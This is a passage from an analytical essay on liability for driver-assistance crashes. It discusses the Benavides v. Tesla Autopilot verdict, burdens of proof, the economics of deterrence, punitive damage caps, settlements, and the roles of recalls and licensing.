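Makers object that a presumption will make them pay for crashes their products did not cause. Germany's main industry federation, the BDI, opposed parts of the German bill on related grounds. In its entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026), the BDI says the reform tilts a balanced system against industry and creates a risk of abusive claims. It wanted courts to read the new rules narrowly and to protect trade secrets better. The chambers of commerce also called for procedural fairness in the disclosure rules in the DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

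Presuming a causal link will make some makers pay for crashes they did not cause, but the ordinary rule also makes mistakes, which leave some victims without compensation. Suppose a defect caused 40 of 100 similar crashes, and no victim can show whether theirs was one of them. Each claim has a 40% chance of being right, so under the ordinary rule all 100 victims lose, and the maker pays nothing for the 40 crashes it caused. If courts treat 40% as "likely" and presume the causal link, the maker pays for all 100 crashes, including the 60 it did not cause.

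The presumption produces 60 wrong results if the maker can never rebut it, compared with 40 under the ordinary rule. But if the maker's records let it disprove causation in 45 of the 60 crashes it did not cause, only 15 wrong results remain. In this example, the presumption produces fewer mistakes than the ordinary rule if the maker can disprove causation in more than 20 of the 60.

The case for a presumption depends on how much better the maker's evidence is than the claimant's. When the dispute is about what the software detected, the maker usually has the logs, the original software and engineers who understand them. The maker also chose what the car would record, so if a log is missing, it is fairer for the maker to lose than the pedestrian. EU lawmakers gave a similar reason in the recitals, citing manufacturers' expert knowledge and better information. They also wanted to avoid reversing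 the burden of proof entirely, so the claimant still has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

This reply is much weaker for claims about how a system's design changed a driver's behaviour. Tesla had no special knowledge of whether McGee would have reached for his phone in an ordinary car. A presumption on that question would favour the plaintiffs without bringing out better evidence, unless the maker had studied how drivers behave with and without its system.

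A court could avoid choosing between these errors by awarding each victim damages in proportion to the probability that the defect caused the injury. In the example, the maker would pay 40% of the loss in all 100 cases. If the losses were equal, its total payments would match the harm it caused. The Dutch Supreme Court accepted this approach in 2006 for a worker whose lung cancer might have come from asbestos or from smoking. But the 40 victims injured by the defect would receive too little, and the other 60 would receive money from a company that had not harmed them. A court would also need an estimate of the probability, which nobody provided in Benavides.

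## What the difficulty of proof does to incentives for safe design

A carmaker that pays for all the harm its cars cause has a financial reason to make every safety improvement that costs less than the harm it prevents. Economists call this effect deterrence. If victims often cannot prove causation, the company pays for only part of the harm, and leaving a defect alone may be cheaper than fixing it.

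### Paying for none of the harm or all of it

The economist Steven Shavell analysed the problem in *Uncertainty over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (1985). Under the "more likely than not" rule, a victim recovers full damages if the system probably caused the crash, and nothing otherwise. A maker whose system causes 40 of 100 similar crashes therefore pays nothing if nobody can tell which 40. If it causes 60, the maker pays for all 100, including the 40 that would have happened anyway.

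Liability jumps from nothing to full damages when the probability of causation passes one half, and this distorts decisions about design. Suppose each crash costs $1 million, 40 crashes a year happen whatever the maker does, and the system causes another 60. Each crash is then 60% likely to have been caused by the system, so the maker pays for all 100, or $100 million a year. If it improves the system until it causes only 40 crashes, the probability falls to one half, the victims lose and the maker pays nothing. Preventing those 20 crashes avoids $20 million of harm but saves the maker $100 million, so liability gives it a reason to spend far too much on preventing them and no reason to prevent the other 40.

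The rule of deciding for the likelier side produces the fewest wrong results when a court knows only the odds, but it does not give makers the right incentives. Real cases can also include evidence, such as McGee's log, that raises the probability of one claim above one half. The rule is weakest for defects that make every driver slightly worse, because a victim who has only statistics loses unless the system more than doubles the risk.

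### Liability in proportion to probability

Shavell showed that making liability proportional to the probability of causation corrects the incentive. In the example, the maker would pay 60% of 100 losses, or $60 million, before the improvement and 50% of 80 losses, or $40 million, after it. It would save $20 million by preventing $20 million of harm, and each further crash it prevented would save it another $1 million.

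Proportional liability overpays some victims and underpays others, and it is also hard to administer. Someone has to estimate the probability that each design caused the crash, and the maker holds most of the data. Many more people would also have claims. If a victim lost $1 million and the probability was 5%, the claim would be worth $50,000, which might not cover the fee of the expert who estimated the probability. A court could refuse claims below, say, 10%, but that would bring back an all-or-nothing cutoff at a lower probability.

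It also fits poorly when two causes were both necessary. McGee was certainly a but-for cause, and the probability that Tesla's design was one too might be, say, 40%. A court would have to combine that probability with Tesla's 33% share of the fault. If it multiplied the two, Tesla would owe about $17 million of the $129 million loss, well under half of what it owes now.

American courts have used a related idea for drugs. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), the California Supreme Court let a woman injured by a drug her mother had taken sue several manufacturers, each liable according to its share of the market, because she could not tell which of them had made the pills. Car crashes pose a different problem, because the car's manufacturer is known.

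### A fix that costs less than the harm

A worked example shows how much incentive can disappear. Suppose a defect in a driver-assistance system will cause $100 million of harm, and a fix costs $40 million. The fix is clearly worth making. But suppose that victims can prove causation in only one case in four, and that juries assign the maker 33% of the responsibility, as in Benavides. Under several liability the maker then expects to pay:

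$100 million × 1/4 × 33% = $8.25 million

The fix would cost the maker $40 million and save it $8.25 million, so it has no financial reason to make it.

Better proof alone would not make the fix worth its cost to the maker. If every victim could prove causation, the maker would pay $33 million, which is still less than the fix costs. If victims could prove causation in only one case in four but collected their whole loss from the maker, it would pay $25 million, also less than the fix costs. Dividing damages by fault may be fair between the maker and the driver, but the fix prevents all of the harm and the maker saves only its own share of the damages.

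Courts could restore the incentive by multiplying the damages. The maker would break even with a multiplier of about 4.8 ($40 million divided by $8.25 million), and its payments would equal the harm with a multiplier of about 12.

The calculation leaves out several things that matter to a real company:

- **Reputation.** Publicity about a crash can cost more than the damages. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, fourteen months after the San Francisco crash.
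- **Recalls.** A regulator may order the fix anyway, in which case delay saves the maker little.
- **Legal costs.** A maker pays its lawyers even when it wins, which strengthens the incentive.
- **Delay.** Benavides Leon died in 2019 and the verdict came in 2025. If a company values money at 8% a year, a payment six years away counts for only 63% of its amount, which weakens the incentive.
- **The driver's own incentives.** A driver risks injury, prosecution and a lawsuit, and may become less careful if someone else will pay.

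Some evidence supports the last effect. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied a 1994 American law that ended most claims against the makers of small aircraft once an aircraft was 18 years old. Accidents became less likely after an aircraft passed that age, and owners and pilots seemed to take more care. The result may not apply to drivers, because pilots are trained and know their aircraft's age, while few drivers think about product liability when deciding whether to use a phone.

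### Punitive damages as a multiplier

Punitive damages can make up for the cases that victims are unable to prove. In *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argue that total damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that the company will have to pay for it. If only one victim in four can win, each winner should receive four times the loss.

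The $200 million punitive award in Benavides was 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, so Tesla owes 5.7 times that share in total. The table applies this multiple, and the limits the parties dispute on appeal, to the $40 million fix.

| Punitive damages | Total payment as a multiple of the maker's share | Liability that the fix would avoid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $8.25 million |
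| Equal to the maker's share (Tesla's constitutional limit) | 2 | $16.5 million |
| Three times the maker's share (Florida's cap, as Tesla reads it) | 4 | $33 million |
| 4.7 times the maker's share (the Benavides award) | 5.7 | $47 million |
| Three times the victims' full loss (Florida's cap, as Judge Bloom read it) | 10.1 | $83 million |

The fix is worthwhile only in the last two rows, and only if every successful victim receives punitive damages. If one in five received them, at the Benavides multiple, the fix would avoid about $16 million in damages.

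Florida law makes punitive damages rare. The plaintiff needs "clear and convincing" evidence of intentional misconduct or of gross negligence, meaning a conscious disregard for life or safety. The state's Supreme Court has compared the required recklessness to that of manslaughter. Under this standard, a company that merely underestimates a risk should not have to pay punitive damages, even if its victims can seldom prove causation.

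The dispute over Florida's cap on punitive damages is about which amount to triple. The statute refers to the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant entitled thereto". Tesla argues that the plaintiffs were entitled only to its 33% share of the loss, which would make the cap $127.7 million. Bloom tripled the full $129 million loss, for a cap of $387 million. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limits on punitive damages and supports Tesla in the appeal, the plaintiffs gave up an exception that might have allowed a larger award.

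Both cite Coates v. R.J. Reynolds, a 2023 tobacco case in which the Florida Supreme Court compared a $16 million punitive award with the $150,000 in compensation left after a reduction for the smoker's own fault. Tesla accepts in its motion that the court did not expressly interpret the cap. Benavides also differs because the other 67% of the fault was McGee's, not the victim's. Still, Tesla has a good point about small shares of fault. On Bloom's reading, a defendant 1% responsible for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation and could owe $900,000 in punitive damages.

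The Constitution separately limits punitive damages. Courts weigh how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and the civil penalties for similar conduct. Tesla says the ratio here is limited to one to one because the compensatory damages are already large. It also compares the punitive award with the federal penalty of $21,000 for one defective vehicle. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that the maximum penalty for a related series of violations is $105 million. The punitive award is more than 9,500 times the penalty for one vehicle but less than twice the maximum for a related series.

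None of these tests directly covers how often other victims fail to prove their cases, the factor that matters most in the economic theory. In BMW v. Gore (1996), the Supreme Court accepted that a higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages may be justified when an injury is hard to detect. But in State Farm v. Campbell (2003), it gave little weight to the argument that the company would rarely be punished. The injuries in Benavides were obvious and only their cause was hard to prove, so the plaintiffs would need a court to extend Gore to cases where the cause is hard to prove.

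The plaintiffs' lawyers gave the jury a different reason for a large award. They said Tesla's net worth of about $77 billion came to $33.7 million for each day since the crash, and asked for an amount that would be a wake-up call. In the economic theory, a company's wealth does not affect the right amount of damages, because a rich company and a poor one would both save money by making a $40 million fix that avoids $47 million of liability.

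### Whether Tesla should pay any punitive damages

Tesla's best argument against the whole award rests on another Autopilot case. Jeremy Banner's estate sued over a fatal crash in a 2018 Model 3 and asked to add a claim for punitive damages. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow the claim, and Judge Kuntz (2025) wrote that the estate had not shown the required level of negligence. The court relied on evidence that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers. Federal courts applying Florida law ordinarily follow the state's appeals courts.

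According to Tesla's motion, Bloom distinguished Banner because it was decided at an earlier stage and seemed to lack evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have avoided them, as other makers had. Tesla and the Washington Legal Foundation reply that Banner's estate had already gathered its evidence when it asked to seek punitive damages. Tesla also points out that by the end of the trial Bloom had ruled out punitive damages based on its handling of the crash data or on Elon Musk's public statements, which McGee had not heard. That left the plaintiffs with Tesla's development of Autopilot and its response to earlier crashes.

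### The argument that awards discourage safety features

Business groups say the award will make cars less safe. The Chamber of Commerce calls the verdict an "innovation tax." It argues that Tesla could have reduced its legal risk by selling the Model S without driver assistance, since the plaintiffs did not claim that every car needs the missing features. It also expects jurors to judge a 2019 car by what became normal later. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that seat belts and airbags may also make some people less careful, so the plaintiffs' theory could apply to almost any safety device.

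Full liability could keep a useful system off the market, because the maker would pay for the crashes its system causes but receive nothing from the people it saves. If a system prevents seven crashes and causes five, the maker may be liable for the five, while the people who would have been hurt in the other seven do not know that the system protected them. Buyers may pay more for a safer car, but they have less reason to pay for the safety of pedestrians.

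The plaintiffs respond that they object to how Tesla released Autopilot. Their lawyer Adam Boumel said Tesla put it on the road "before it was ready and before it was safe", Insurance Journal reports. In closing arguments, the plaintiffs told jurors that an award would lead Tesla to make better choices. Two of their three proposed changes would have limited or supervised Autopilot without removing it, and the car's software already had a state in which the steering function was unavailable. Such a change would usually cost a maker that earns money from driver assistance less than giving up the product.

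The business groups are more persuasive about braking. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it. The Chamber is right that a jury reviewing one crash sees the benefit of earlier braking more easily than this risk.

The Washington Legal Foundation cites a National Safety Council summary linking driver-assistance features to fewer crashes and insurance claims. The summary covers several features, and the evidence is much stronger for automatic emergency braking than for systems that steer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose data the summary uses, reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

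Studies of other industries support both sides:

- W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), found that manufacturers spent more on research as expected liability rose from low to moderate levels, and less when it became very high. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%.
- Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), studied companies that supplied plastics for medical implants. When those suppliers' risk of lawsuits jumped, innovation in implants fell sharply.
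- Polinsky and Shavell, in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), found little statistical evidence that product liability had made widely sold products safer, and argued that its legal costs often outweigh its benefits.

The Washington Legal Foundation quotes Viscusi's later warning that liability often blocks innovations that would reduce accidents. His earlier figures suggest that the effect depends on the amount of liability, and nobody has measured where Tesla's exposure falls in that range. The implant study is the most worrying for carmakers, because a small sensor supplier could face a claim far larger than its profit on the part. None of this research covers driving software.

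### Settlements

A verdict also affects how much other cases settle for. Fortune (2025) reports that many earlier suits against Tesla were dismissed or settled, and that Tesla refused the Benavides plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. Counting only the payments, refusing made sense if Tesla put the chance of a $243 million judgment below about one in four and expected to pay nothing otherwise.

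Tesla settled two other fatal cases in 2026, both on undisclosed terms. In June it settled the case of Johna Story, 71, who had got out of her car on an Arizona highway in 2023 to direct traffic around earlier crashes. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving hit her at high speed. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes hers as the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation.

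According to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case*, the September settlement ended a suit over a 2023 crash in California that killed Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez. His Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire truck parked across a motorway with its lights flashing. The car's data indicated that he, like McGee, had generally kept a hand on the wheel. Tesla settled less than two months before trial, after the judge had found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading".

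Both settlements came after Bloom upheld the Benavides verdict, which may have raised the cost of going to trial. Marquette Law School suggested in 2025 that Tesla should take the verdict as a warning not to rely on blaming the driver. But Tesla had also settled such cases before the verdict, so the timing is weak evidence that the verdict led to these settlements.

A confidential settlement can still deter, since the maker pays, but later victims do not learn what the case was worth, and no jury decides whether the system caused the crash. If victims with strong evidence settle in private and those with weak evidence lose in public, the published results will make the systems look less responsible for crashes than they are.

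### What prompted design changes

Tesla's known changes to its systems mostly followed pressure from regulators. In August 2016, three months after a fatal crash and while NHTSA was investigating, it introduced the strikeout rule. The 2023 recall followed NHTSA's findings on Autopilot, and Tesla agreed to drop the name "Autopilot" in California when it faced a sales suspension there. In April 2026, after NHTSA began investigating whether Full Self-Driving copes with glare, dust and fog, Tesla executives said the company had changed cameras on older cars.

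Lawsuits may have contributed in ways no one outside Tesla can see. Tesla argues that the strikeout rule shows it was taking misuse seriously before the Card Sound Road crash. The rule is also an example of a maker responding to a problem with a cheap measure that doesn't solve it, since McGee cleared his strikeouts by shifting into Park.

### The person nearest the crash

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people blame the nearest human when automated systems fail, even if that person had limited control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its maker. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

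The Tempe crash fits her argument. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Statistics can have the same effect. The Washington Legal Foundation's brief cites a 2017 NHTSA report for the claim that human error is the major factor in 94% of fatal crashes. The survey behind that figure recorded the last failure before each crash, and when NHTSA published the results, it cautioned that the last failure was not the same as the cause or the fault.

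Elish's argument applies directly to design, because a maker pays less when there is a person to blame. In the worked example, a supervising driver takes 67% of the responsibility, so fixing the defect saves the maker $8.25 million. If the same defect were in a driverless car and nobody else was at fault, fixing it would save the maker $25 million. Comparative fault therefore gives a maker some reason to keep a human formally in charge, even if people supervise badly. The argument does not excuse McGee, who knew that he had to watch the road, and removing all of a driver's responsibility would give the driver less reason to be careful.

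### The incentive to record less

Good records make causation easier to prove, which increases the liability of a maker with a defective system. If a fuller log let victims prove causation in three out of four cases instead of one out of four, the maker in the example would expect to pay $24.75 million instead of $8.25 million. Keeping the log would cost it $16.5 million in extra liability, plus storage.

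Crash records help a maker more when its system is seldom at fault. Within days of the crash in Katy, Tesla used the pedal data to respond to the driver's account. A maker could keep the data that usually helps it, such as the driver's inputs, and discard what its software detected. Where the law requires logging, the EU's presumption of defect reduces the advantage of selective recordkeeping, because a missing log counts against the maker.

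### Recalls and licences

NHTSA can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even if no individual victim could prove causation. A recall also covers every car with the defect. In the worked example, a recall would force the manufacturer to make the $40 million fix whatever juries decided. The Benavides judgment pays the people hurt in one crash but does not require Tesla to change anything.

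Recalls can also be slow. Story died in 2023, NHTSA opened its investigation in 2024, and the agency moved it to a deeper stage, an engineering analysis, in March 2026. Electrek reported in July that the analysis covered 3.2 million vehicles and was one step short of a forced recall. NHTSA had found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras were impaired until immediately before impact. A recall may also fail to fix the problem, and NHTSA has doubts about the Autopilot remedy.

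Under licensing, a company must show that its system is safe before using it. Britain will authorise self-driving vehicles in this way, and California suspended Cruise's permits without waiting for a court to decide which vehicle had caused which injury. But American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal standards, and no federal standard sets how well driving software must drive. California requires permits only for automated driving, so a Level 2 system like McGee's needs none. Licensing can also delay a system that would save lives, and the lives lost to the delay are harder to count than crashes.

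*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) explains that liability has the advantage when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, while regulation does when companies can escape lawsuits or could not pay for the harm. Makers of driving software know far more about their risks than regulators do, but they can often escape liability because causation is hard to prove, which is a reason to use both liability and regulation.

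Regulation and liability can also interfere with each other. Tesla and its supporters argue that a maker that meets industry standards should not owe punitive damages. Florida Senate Bill 1616, which would have limited the liability of makers of advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances, died in committee in March 2026 but could be reintroduced. Such protection is easier to justify when a regulator has tested the design. In 2019 no binding standard required Tesla to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, and Tesla could ignore the NTSB's recommendation to do so.
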